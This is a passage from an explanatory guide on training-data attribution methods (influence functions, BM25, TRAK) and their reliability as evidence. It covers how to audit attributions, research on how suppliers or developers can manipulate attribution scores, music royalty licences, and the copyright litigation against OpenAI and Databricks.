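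Another reason to think so is that, for less common names, the researchers' filter also removed sentences that mention only one of the two. Some of the "misses" were therefore part of the text whose removal made the model lose the fact.

The same is true of grammar. A model can learn something about "The boy hurt himself" from "The boy hurt his knee", which contains no reflexive pronoun. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* confirms this by retraining. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers found the most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Removing them from the training data lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences did. For 14 of the patterns, these sentences had less vocabulary in common with the test sentences than direct examples did, so shared words did not explain their influence.

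Other misses look like errors of the method. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top-ranked sentences for facts were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The method scales every sentence's gradient to the same length, so a single name counts for more in a very short text. Without further retraining, nobody can tell how many misses were real influences and how many were errors of this kind.

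### Why keyword search wins some tests and loses others

BM25 beats gradient methods by a wide margin in some studies and loses to them in others. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found both results with the same models. The table shows how much of the supporting text each method ranked in its top 50, using Llama 3.1 8B. LESS is a version of gradient similarity that adjusts for the optimizer.

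| Test | BM25 | Gradient similarity | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | 0.866 | 0.257 | 0.036 |
| Facts with altered answers | 0.313 | 0.626 | 0.491 |

In the first test, the supporting sentences share names with the question, so a keyword search finds them easily. For the second, Jiao and colleagues replaced some answers throughout the training data, for example changing "Italy" to "Canada". After learning from one example that an Italian cheese was created in Canada, a model answered that an Italian businessman had died in Canada. The two examples share a false pattern but almost no words, so a keyword search such as BM25 can't connect them.

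BM25 did well on CATT even though the questions had new wording, because the invented function names appeared in few documents other than the right ones. In *Under the Influence*, BM25 was perfect for reflexive pronouns, which it can match by words such as "himself". It was weak on facts because the ranking compared "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany". These differ only in the country, so every sentence that mentions France scored high. Ranking by the correct sentence alone improved BM25's results considerably.

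BM25 therefore performs best when the output shares rare words with its source and with few other documents. The output probably shares such words with the newspaper's article, but it would also share them with every copy of that article.

A method that is good at finding supporting text may still be poor at finding the examples that caused an answer. On the ordinary facts, Jiao and colleagues removed each method's ten highest-ranked examples and retrained Llama 3.1 8B. The model still answered 39.3% of the questions correctly without BM25's choices, but only 29.3% without LESS's, although LESS had found almost none of the sentences that state the facts. In the test with altered answers, removing BM25's choices left 27.3% of the false answers in place, while removing gradient similarity's choices left 1.0%.

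### Documents that only resemble the cause

A defendant will want to know how often a method attributes an output to a document that didn't influence it. *DATE-LM* comes closest to measuring this in a test about harmful content. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe conversations with 10,000 harmless ones and tested how well each method ranked the unsafe ones first. They then added conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, which look like the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

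| Method and model | Without the refusals | With the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of internal values, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a classifier that only reads the text | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The attribution methods often misidentified refusals as unsafe examples, while the classifier was almost unaffected. An attribution method could similarly select an article that resembles the true source but states a different figure.

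These tests were also easier than an expert's task in a dispute, which is to explain the model's own answer. Jiao and colleagues measured influence on held-out examples of unsafe conversations. When they instead used unsafe answers that Pythia 1B had written, LESS's average precision fell from 0.724 to 0.006 on one collection and from 1.000 to 0.002 on another, which is no better than guessing. They attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of such answers. The result comes from one small model.

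### Deleting the documents that the scores single out

A but-for claim requires correctly predicting what would change if training examples were deleted. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tests such predictions on four open-weight models with one to seven billion parameters. It uses EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by how much they are predicted to strengthen or weaken a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. It then deletes the top or bottom 2.5% of examples, or doubles their weight, and retrains the models.

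The effects were no more reliable than those of changing random examples, and some went in the opposite direction from the prediction. The researchers kept the data in the same order, so reshuffling can't explain the failure. In a second experiment, they measured how well OLMo2-7B handled harmful requests. Its score on one set of requests fell from 0.792 to 0.784 when they deleted the supposedly most helpful examples, and fell by the same amount when they instead deleted the supposedly most harmful ones.

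Rewriting the answers in the same examples while keeping the questions had large effects. When the supposedly helpful examples were rewritten to encourage compliance, the score fell to 0.334. Rewriting random examples lowered it almost as far, to 0.346, but the gap was wider on another set of requests, where the scores were 0.416 for the supposedly helpful examples and 0.631 for random ones. In the main experiment on unanswerable questions, rewriting the selected examples consistently had more effect than rewriting random ones.

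The scores thus identified examples that could be used to change the model's behaviour, but they did not predict what would happen without those examples. Deletion worked better in *DATE-LM*, perhaps because a model learns a fact from only a few examples. It may learn a habit, such as declining to answer, from thousands, and the remaining examples would then make up for any that were deleted. If so, influence scores are safer evidence of what shaped a specific figure in an answer than of what shaped a chatbot's general tendencies.

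### When methods disagree

Two experts who use different methods will often rank the same documents differently. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, the model's internal values, separate embedding models that represent a text's meaning as numbers, and shared words. The researchers fine-tuned seven base models with up to eight billion weights on five tasks, then used each method to score 1,000 random documents for every model and task.

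Different kinds of attribution methods showed little agreement. For example, the rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The pattern was similar for every base model.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only between shared words and embeddings. These figures may overstate agreement because the test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative. A method that ranks all documents in exactly the reverse order would therefore count as a perfect predictor.

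Schoenegger and Roth found some of the reasons by reading the documents that the methods treated as most similar. BM25 often matched standard phrases that recur in many prompts. Other methods grouped documents by the type of answer, for example putting refusals of unsafe requests with statements about a model's knowledge cutoff.

Comparing two attribution methods doesn't show which one is wrong if they disagree, or that both are right if they agree. Two methods that use the same gradients can make the same mistake, so the second adds less support than an independent test would. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim and omit negative results from the others. An expert who tried several methods should report the results of all of them.

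### Why an average correlation is not an error rate

Suppose a method has an average LDS of 0.4 over 50 outputs. It might score 0.4 on every output, or 1.0 on 20 of them and 0 on the other 30. The newspaper has one output and can't tell from the average which group it belongs to.

Even a correlation for the disputed output itself would lump together blaming a document that had no effect and overlooking one that did. It would also describe sums over many documents, not the effect of one. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* points out that models that combine documents differently can give them identical individual scores. The LDS can't distinguish such models because it checks only the sums.

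A precision of 26% in the top ten means that about a quarter of the sentences the method ranked highest stated the fact. But the newspaper named its article before anyone ran the method, so the court needs to know how often a document with no effect would score as high as the article. If that false-positive rate is 1%, a search through five million irrelevant documents would flag 50,000 of them, while a test of one irrelevant article named in advance would have a 1% chance of flagging it.

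Planted facts offer a practical way to measure this rate, because one training run can include hundreds of them. The expert could add 300 invented facts to a comparable model's training data, each with one article that states it and one decoy that covers the same subject without stating it. She would then retrain once without the decoys, to confirm that the model didn't need them to learn the facts. If none of the 300 decoys scores above her cutoff, the upper 95% confidence limit for the false-positive rate is about 1%, since

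0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This calculation treats the 300 results as independent, but they all come from one model, so she should repeat the test on several training runs. The limit also applies only to documents like the decoys. If the newspaper's rivals published near-copies of its article, she needs decoys that resemble them.

### What researchers have not tested on large models

All these accuracy figures come from small models or from fine-tuning:

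| Check | Largest model | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, pretraining | 1.38 billion weights, 18.2 billion tokens | Pretraining |
| Random subsets, MAGIC | 2 billion weights | Fine-tuning |
| Single deletions | 1 billion weights | Fine-tuning |
| Planted or altered facts | 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning |
| Filtered corpus | GPT-2 medium, 5.6 billion tokens | Pretraining |

OLMoTrace searches 4.6 trillion tokens of OLMo training data, about 250 times as many as the largest of these pretraining tests used. Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion weights but did not retrain a model of that size to check the scores. *Under the Influence* cites another study of EK-FAC, on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents that support a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. That result does not show whether the documents caused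 the models' outputs. Jiao and colleagues consider the LDS infeasible to calculate for much larger models because it takes hundreds of training runs.

Extrapolating from the small models is also unsafe. *Under the Influence* found clearly higher precision for reflexive pronouns in models with less training data, but little change for the other grammatical patterns. Earlier work suggests that influence in larger models depends more on abstract similarity, which could make the true source of a figure either harder or easier to find.

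Commercial chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, where deleting one record changes the model's next attempts and therefore its later training data. *RL-IF* (2026) accounts for this by generating new attempts after each deletion and averaging 32 training runs for each subset. However, it was tested only on simulated walking robots, over two rounds of training.

Accuracy is also hard to measure for long answers. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that free-form text may combine facts, style and structure from many documents, so no single training example is the known right answer. It relies instead on the tail-patch score, which measures how much the probability of the text changes after further training on the top-ranked documents. This takes less compute than full retraining, and the paper compares the two. The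 tail-patch score shows what a document can teach the finished model, so an article that the developer never used could pass this check just as well if it says that 14 of 60 schools failed.

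## Auditing an attribution that someone else produced

Suppose the chatbot's developer responds to the newspaper with its own report. The developer scored the training data with TRAK for the words "14 of 60", found that 3,000 documents scored higher than the article, and concluded that the article made no difference. The newspaper's auditor can start with the checks that take the least work and move roughly in order to those that take the most, because if the result fails an early check, she can skip the rest.

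### Checking what the developer ran

She first establishes which behaviour, intervention and training process the scores are based on. She also needs the software version, the random seeds, settings such as the damping term λ, and the raw score of every document. A ranking alone doesn't show whether the 3,000 documents scored ten times as high as the article or only slightly higher.

The logs of the original chat session show which model answered and which pages the search fetched. If the article was in the prompt, a report about training data is about the wrong source. She should ask for the logs immediately, because companies and agencies delete them. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* describes a visa case in which the Canadian immigration authority deleted its officers' spreadsheets every day, so the applicants could no longer get them. OpenAI's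 handling of its chat logs also led to a court fight.

Next she checks that the developer scored the same model that gave the answer. She can compare a hash of the scored weights, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, with the hash in the deployment records. If the two match, the models are the same. Without such records, she can give the scored model the original prompt and compare its log-probabilities with the logged ones.

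The data must also be complete, because no method can rank a document that the developer left out. The developer may have scored the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data, or removed duplicates in a way that dropped the original article and kept a copy. An auditor can test for gaps by extracting text from the model. If the model reproduces a long, unusual passage that is not in the supplied data, the data is incomplete.

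### Repeating the result and testing it on known cases

TRAK compresses gradients with a random matrix, so the auditor can repeat the scoring with other matrices without training any new models. If the article's rank varies between 40 and 4,000 across those runs, its rank in the report means little. Training is also random, but measuring the effect of that randomness requires several trained models.

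She then compares the ranking with one from a method that doesn't use gradients, such as a keyword search. If the two rankings disagree, she reads the documents near the top of only one, since these may reveal a missing copy or a preference for short fragments.

An auditor can use planted facts and decoys to measure how often the developer's procedure is right. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the finished model on documents the auditor supplies. The developer's staff should run the attribution without knowing which documents are decoys, or they could adjust the settings until the planted facts ranked highest. The resulting error rates apply only to fine-tuning.

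In the last check, the developer retrains the model once without the 3,000 top-ranked documents, once without 3,000 random ones, and once without the article and its copies. If only the third removal makes the model unlikely to output "14 of 60", the ranking was wrong.

Partial retraining takes less compute than full retraining. The developer restarts from the last checkpoint before the model first trained on any of the documents in question, and continues with the same data minus those documents. If the first of them came 90% of the way through training, the rerun takes a tenth of the compute of a full one. This works only if the developer kept the checkpoint and the data order.

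### How a data supplier can inflate its score

These checks assume that any errors are honest mistakes. If scores decide who gets paid, data suppliers have a reason to influence them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting in which a developer buys training data in rounds. For each test example, the developer pays the same amount for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores. A dishonest supplier, without access to the developer's data, weights or scores, makes small changes to real examples before handing them over.

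The researchers tested two strategies. In the first, the supplier trains stand-in models on similar data and adjusts its examples to score high on them. This multiplied its share of the pay by two to five. In the second, the supplier needs only the answers of the developer's existing model, and exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples high scores. The table shows the supplier's share of the pay under the second strategy.

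| Task and model | Attribution method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple classifier | Influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| Small set of digits, simple network | Data Shapley (estimated Shapley values) | 1.12% | 2.18% |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% |

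The supplier provided 100 of 11,000 training images in most of the image tests and 20 of 6,274 passages in the text test. As a control, Wang and colleagues made random changes of the same size. These had almost no effect on the share for digits but raised the share for photographs from 0.95% to 1.25%, so part of the rise to 1.76% may come simply from altering the images.

The models were tiny, and the supplier had to act before training. A newspaper that published its article years before the dispute could hardly have done this. But if a party supplied the data, an auditor should compare the training copy with an independently archived original and ask about every difference.

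### How a developer can lower someone else's score

A developer has more control than a supplier because it decides how to train the model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) showed that a developer can use this control to manipulate influence-function attributions for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) found that a developer can reduce authors' pay with ordinary training steps, without knowing which attribution method an outside auditor will use.

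In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 11 million weights on 20 old books. They treated five as free to the developer and the other 15 as earning their authors a share of each dollar. Then they fine-tuned the model on those 15. Training on a text shrinks its gradients, so methods that favour large gradients give it lower scores. In some versions, they also trained the model to predict the free books worse, which enlarges those books' gradients.

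| Model | Authors' share, TRAK | Authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on unseen text by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the authors' books | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| The same, with mild unlearning of the free books | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| The same, with stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

Keating and colleagues argue that the developer gets more out of the authors' books while paying less for them. Their main evidence is that another language model, asked which book a generated text sounds like, picked the right one 67.4% of the time for the original model and 82.1% for the last model in the table. But that last model is also much worse at predicting the next character of the authors' text, so the developer would save money but have a weaker product. The researchers also did not compare the outputs with those of a model trained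 without the authors' books, so nobody knows what the correct shares were.

The auditor should therefore ask for the model from before fine-tuning and score both versions. If the article's score drops sharply while the model still gives "14 of 60" just as readily, she has a reason to insist on the removal test.

One proposed defence puts guaranteed limits on how far a score can move. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate a range for each training example's influence that holds under every shift in the training data up to a chosen size. They certify the order of two examples if no such shift can reverse it. For an image classifier, the usual measure of distance between examples gave ranges too wide to certify any pairs. When they measured distance relative to how much the model's internal features vary, they certified 68.7% of pairs.

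This guarantee holds only for shifts that are small by that measure. It also assumes the trained network's features are fixed, so it doesn't cover a developer who changes the network itself, as in the experiment with the 20 books.

### Choosing the convenient method

Someone can get a favorable attribution without tampering by choosing among methods that disagree, as methods of different kinds usually do. In the last row of the table above, the authors earn $0.26 under TRAK and $0.60 under LoGra for the same model. A developer would prefer to report TRAK and the authors LoGra, and each could cite published papers in support.

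The same freedom raises the rate of false accusations. Suppose a claimant tries ten methods, each of which flags an irrelevant article 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Related methods share errors, which lowers this figure, but trying several settings for each method raises it again. A court that sees only the successful run would assume an error rate of 5%.

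The expert's dated plan, written before the first run, prevents this if it also fixes the method's settings and threshold, and if she deposits it with the court or the other side. The parties can still run other methods if they report every run, including those that failed or were stopped early. The auditor can check the list against the computing records. If the developer reports two runs but its machines were busy long enough for twelve, the auditor should ask about the other ten.

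### Checking a powerful developer with little computing power

The auditor may be unable to repeat the developer's work. For example, researchers trained three million small image classifiers to produce one set of attribution scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes an interactive proof, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more and accepts the result only if the answers pass the verifier's checks. In an audit, the developer is the prover and the auditor is the verifier.

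An auditor can retrain on a few random subsets of the data and see how well the scores predict the results, but this check can miss scores that a developer has lowered. Suppose two copies of the article are in the data, and the model gives the figure with certainty if it trained on at least one of them and never otherwise. The best linear prediction of the probability starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each copy. Its average squared error over the four possible subsets is 0.0625. A developer that pays by score could halve both scores and start at 0.5 instead. The error would rise only to 0.094, so an auditor who accepts anything below 0.1 would not notice the change.

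The auditor therefore has to compare the error with the lowest that any scores could achieve. She can estimate that minimum without finding the best scores. She takes pairs of random subsets that agree to a chosen degree ρ, multiplies the two measured results, and averages over many pairs. The average is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …

Here B₀ comes from the overall mean, B₁ from documents acting singly, and the later terms from groups of two or more. At ρ = 1 the two subsets are identical and h is the sum of all the terms. We can find B₀ and B₁ from h at small values of ρ. Linear scores can't capture the group terms, so their minimum error is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. With the two copies, h(ρ) = 0.5625 + 0.125ρ + 0.0625ρ², so the minimum error is again 0.0625.

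The protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the developer a long list of random subsets with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns the models with its attribution scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked ones herself. If any differs from the developer's version, she rejects the result.
4. She uses the developer's models to estimate the minimum error, and trains some more models of her own to measure the error of the scores. She accepts the scores if the two errors are close.

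Karchmer and colleagues prove that an honest developer with the best scores passes the audit with probability at least 1 − δ. A dishonest developer, even with unlimited computing power, has at most a δ chance of getting the auditor to accept scores whose error exceeds the minimum by more than ε. The number of training runs the auditor needs is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of documents. The length of the developer's list grows with 1/ε³.

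That can still be a lot of training. With a δ of 5% and an ε of 0.01, the auditor's formula gives about 30,000 runs, multiplied by a constant that the proof doesn't specify.

The guarantee also applies to the scores as a whole, not to each document. If every subset includes each document with probability one half, the excess error is a quarter of the sum of the squared errors in the scores. With an ε of 0.01, a developer could pass the audit while reporting zero for an article that raises the probability of the figure by 20 percentage points, as long as the other scores were right. Ruling out a hidden effect of one point would take billions of runs. For a single named article, comparing models trained with and without it takes far less compute.

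The proof saves computing power, but the auditor still needs a copy of the training set to do her own runs, and both sides have to agree on that set. Training also has to be repeatable enough for her to recognize a false model. The protocol doesn't show that the developer used the agreed data to train the chatbot.

### When the developer refuses access

US courts have dealt with this problem in criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a commercial program that analyses mixed DNA samples. It calculates how much better the evidence fits if the defendant's DNA is in the mixture than if it is not. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* found 24 cases in which the defence asked for the source code, and the courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

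The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. Courts refused in 12 of 13 cases under the Frye test and in 3 of 4 under Daubert, although Daubert lists testability and error rates among its factors. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that patents and published articles already described the method and that studies had validated it.

A New Jersey court reached the opposite decision in *State v. Pickett* (2021). It noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies. The defence could also cite a similar program, FST, whose owner had been ordered by another court to disclose its source code. An audit of that code found that FST left out some of the DNA data, an undocumented step that could make guilt look more likely.

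Attribution software raises the same difficulty. A published paper on TRAK explains the formula, but not which λ the developer chose or which documents it left out. The auditor may have to show why she needs the files before a court will order the developer to hand them over, even though she needs the files to show this. The same study calls this the privatization of proof and lists what the developer usually has and the other side lacks: the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

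The study proposes a three-part test for judges:

1. Would the party be unable to prove its claim now, but able to if it had the developer's access?
2. Is the benefit of the requested access, relative to the developer's risk, at least as high as for the minimum access needed to reproduce the basis of the claim?
3. Can the developer offer a substitute that serves the purpose equally well at no worse a ratio of benefit to risk?

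No court has to follow this, and judges would struggle to measure benefit and risk in the same units. The last part is the most practical for attribution. A newspaper that can't get the model's weights could ask the developer to run removals in a secure environment, where the auditor chooses which documents to remove and watches the runs.

### Royalties, documentation and debugging

Music licensing already uses attribution for decisions that each have much less at stake. In September 2025, STIM, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, launched a licence for AI companies. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes it as a pilot with the AI music company Songfox and the attribution company Sureel. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, an AI company must use an approved attribution provider and report which works influenced the generated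 music, and by how much.

Under STIM's licence, all the licensed works share the payment for training equally. Attribution determines only the payment for generated music, and where it is unreliable, STIM bases that payment on how the AI service used the works in training. STIM calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially requires monthly analyses to evaluate the technology. Its pages on the licence give no error rate. In Canada, SOCAN (2026) announced a collaboration with the company Musical AI on attribution and reporting, which SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* calls exploratory.

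The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for royalties need only be fit for its purpose, since music markets already divide money by samples, proxies and negotiated rules. This is reasonable for random errors. If each of 10,000 payments to a songwriter is off by 50% at random, the total is typically off by only 0.5%. But bias does not average out. A method that underpays her by 17% each time underpays her by 17% in total. Writers in the 20-book experiment lost about that much under LoGra.

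Royalty schemes therefore need audits for bias, preferably by someone with no share in the pool. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner agreed to buy Sureel in June 2026. Sureel, which measures influence, would then belong to a company that earns royalties. That is a reason for STIM to have someone else plant known cases, though it doesn't show that Sureel's scores favour Warner.

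The EU AI Act creates records that can help with an audit, though it does not require developers to attribute outputs. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document the type and origin of their training data and how they selected it, with some exceptions for open-source models. The EU's AI Office can request this documentation. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template requires them to list the main datasets and, for larger companies, the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content, but not individual articles. A newspaper that finds its domain in the summary could use that to support a request for the underlying data.

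Developers use attribution to trace unwanted behaviour to training data. In one test, Li and colleagues ranked an image classifier's training examples by self-influence, a measure of how unusual an example is to the model. The top 20% contained 94.1% of the wrong labels. Before telling a regulator that certain documents caused a chatbot's bad advice, a developer would still need to compare the effect of removing those documents with the effect of removing random ones.

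## What courts have received as proof of what a model learned

Judges have received searches of training data, chat logs, passages that models reproduced, and developers' admissions. None of the briefs and rulings below relies on influence functions or context attribution, though a sealed expert report could contain an attribution score. PPC Land notes in *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* that redactions in the New York litigation hide much of what each side considers its strongest material.

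Copyright claims rarely require an attribution score. A developer that copies an article into a training set has made a copy even if the model learns nothing from it. The dispute is then about whether the copying was legal, which in the US usually depends on fair use. For a claim about an output, the main evidence is a comparison of the output with the copyrighted text.

Attribution would matter most when an answer paraphrases its source, but copyright gives a newspaper little protection against paraphrase. In 2025 the judge in the New York litigation wrote that two works are not substantially similar if they share only facts and ideas. So even perfect proof that "14 of 60" came from the newspaper's article would not make the chatbot's answer an infringement.

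### Finding articles in OpenAI's training data

*In re OpenAI* combines lawsuits by The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The news publishers' claims cover 10.8 million articles. The most direct evidence that OpenAI copied an article is a match in its training data.

In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it trained on news articles. It says they were included in a filtered version of Common Crawl (a public index of billions of web pages) and in other datasets that it built itself. That doesn't establish that any particular article was included, so the publishers still need to search.

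OpenAI also says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, according to PayAuthors' filing summary, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Blocking a domain doesn't remove copies of its articles on other sites. If thirty sites had copied the school water story, blocking the newspaper's own site would have left thirty copies in the data.

In September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the other side could inspect the data on laptops OpenAI supplied, and the court ordered one. The publishers now say that OpenAI could have run the searches itself.

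### Exhibit J and the dispute over prompts

The Times attached Exhibit J to its December 2023 complaint, with 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing passages from its articles. The prompts came from the beginnings of those articles. OpenAI replied in early 2024 that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had given the model parts of the articles it was trying to reproduce, which OpenAI said normal users don't do.

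The objection is good if the question is what ChatGPT's users receive, but weak if it is what the model memorized, because researchers also test for memorization by supplying the start of a passage and checking the continuation. Making many attempts doesn't invalidate the test, because a long match is so unlikely by chance, but an expert would have to report the failed attempts and run the same test on newer articles as a control.

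Experts for both sides later ran larger studies. OpenAI's brief gives these results:

| Who ran the study | What they tried | What the models reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 randomly selected articles, giving over 68,000 outputs | Nothing |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 prompts designed to force out the text of 19 articles | 2.3% of the articles' content on average |
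| Experts for the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, partly on non-public models and special settings | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of these publishers' articles, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

OpenAI treats these figures as evidence that reproduction is rare. It compares the 4.4% with the 16% of a book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in the *Google Books* case, which Google won. But in a large archive even 2.6% is a large number of articles, 26,000 for every million.

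The result of zero also doesn't rule out memorization. If the 710 articles were a simple random sample of the 10.8 million, such prompts could still bring out up to about 0.4% of them, or some 45,000 articles, at the 95% upper limit. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles, so an empty result may reflect those refusals rather than a lack of memorized text.

### Counting copies in chat logs

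OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles to measure what users receive. He found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts ran their own searches. The last column converts the rates in OpenAI's brief into numbers of conversations.

| Whose expert | Rate | Conversations, if the rate is a share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
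| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News papers | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

A count of conversations must be a whole number, so at least the last two rates must have another denominator, perhaps individual messages. The rates for the publishers' experts also cover only their own clients' articles. To compare the rates, a judge would need the raw counts and the definition of a match behind each one.

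Random sampling error is modest with 24 cases, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 36. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions. The longest passages the brief mentions from the publishers' searches are 29 and 43 words, and only the 43-word passage would meet the usual 50-token minimum in memorization studies.

The rate of matches in the logs depends on what people ask for as well as on what the model learned. According to OpenAI, two-thirds of the Times's articles in the case date from before 1981, and few users have reason to request articles that old. A model could have memorized thousands of them without one appearing in the logs. A match also doesn't show that the text came from the model's weights, because ChatGPT may have fetched the page or the user may have pasted it.

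For fetched pages, the parties have a record of what the system received. OpenAI says in its brief that in over 96% of the cases where the publishers accuse its browsing tool of copying an article, the tool received only a search result with a short snippet and never requested the page. Such records would help an expert reconstruct a prompt for context attribution. The brief doesn't describe any test that removed a snippet or page to see how the answer changed.

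### The publishers' motion for sanctions

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of this evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They accuse the company of hiding for two years that it could search its training data and chat logs for their articles and had already done so.

The publishers' main evidence is the testimony of Vincent Monaco, whom OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf. In May 2025 he had declared that OpenAI's systems could not search a large set of chat logs for specific content. According to the publishers, the court found that he came to his first deposition badly prepared and that OpenAI had wrongly kept him from answering relevant questions. It ordered a second deposition, held in April 2026 after the two sides had finished collecting evidence. The publishers say he admitted there that the searches were possible, but the public version blacks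 out his exact words.

News Plaintiffs also attack the sample of 20 million conversations. They accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, some of them after the court had ordered it to keep them. They further allege that OpenAI replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that the logs became unusable. They want the judge to:

1. bar OpenAI from using the sample for any purpose;
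2. find that the logs show substantial and systematic use and reproduction of the publishers' articles, or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly;
3. bar OpenAI from arguing the opposite;
4. tell the jury that these findings are binding;
5. make OpenAI pay the publishers' costs of obtaining the evidence.

These are one side's allegations, and the court has already refused a related request for analyses that OpenAI made after the lawsuits began, though the publishers may ask again. If the allegations are true, the confidence interval of 15 to 36 doesn't account for the resulting error, because it covers only chance in drawing the sample. Suppose OpenAI's deletions and replacements had removed nine out of ten conversations that contained copied text and left all other conversations alone. The true rate would be ten times the measured one, and nobody could detect the difference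 from the remaining logs.

### What Judge Stein has to decide

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers each asked for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a claim without a trial if the parties don't genuinely dispute any fact that matters. The book authors filed their own motion asking the court to reject the fair use defence. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on November 6. He had not ruled by November 11.

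The publishers make one argument that resembles attribution, because it concerns the effect of removing a group of documents from the training data. In their October brief, described in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), they point out that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalize. This means the models would keep their general abilities if all the news were removed. The publishers conclude that OpenAI had no justification for copying the articles.

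The admission concerns general abilities, not individual facts. A model that never trained on a newspaper could still write fluently, but it might be unable to give the figure "14 of 60" without having trained on that one article. No party appears to have retrained a model to test either claim.

### An expert who used ChatGPT as a judge

In California, book authors are suing Databricks and MosaicML, an AI company that Databricks bought, in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books, so the authors don't need an extraction test to prove that it copied their books.

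The authors accuse Databricks of using their books while it developed its DBRX models. Databricks replied that the complaint describes copying only in early development, not in the training of the finished model. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had at first dismissed this claim, but he let it proceed in April 2026 in his *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. The authors can pursue the claim without showing that the finished DBRX models learned anything from their books.

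They nevertheless hired an expert, who used ChatGPT to conclude that a model memorizes their works and styles. *Witness's Reliance On AI Means He Can't Be An Expert* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that the defendants want the court to exclude him, arguing that prompting ChatGPT and parroting its answers doesn't make someone an expert. The authors reply that he is an expert in training and using language models, that using one as a judge is a legitimate method, and that he easily meets the standard for admission, as Mealey's reported in August.

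Mealey's doesn't name the target of the argument about ChatGPT. The motions before the judge concern two witnesses, Shawn Shan and Mark Seeley. Shan is a computer scientist known for tools that protect artists' images from AI training, and Seeley is a lawyer from scientific publishing. The description fits Shan, so he is probably the target, but this is an inference from their professions.

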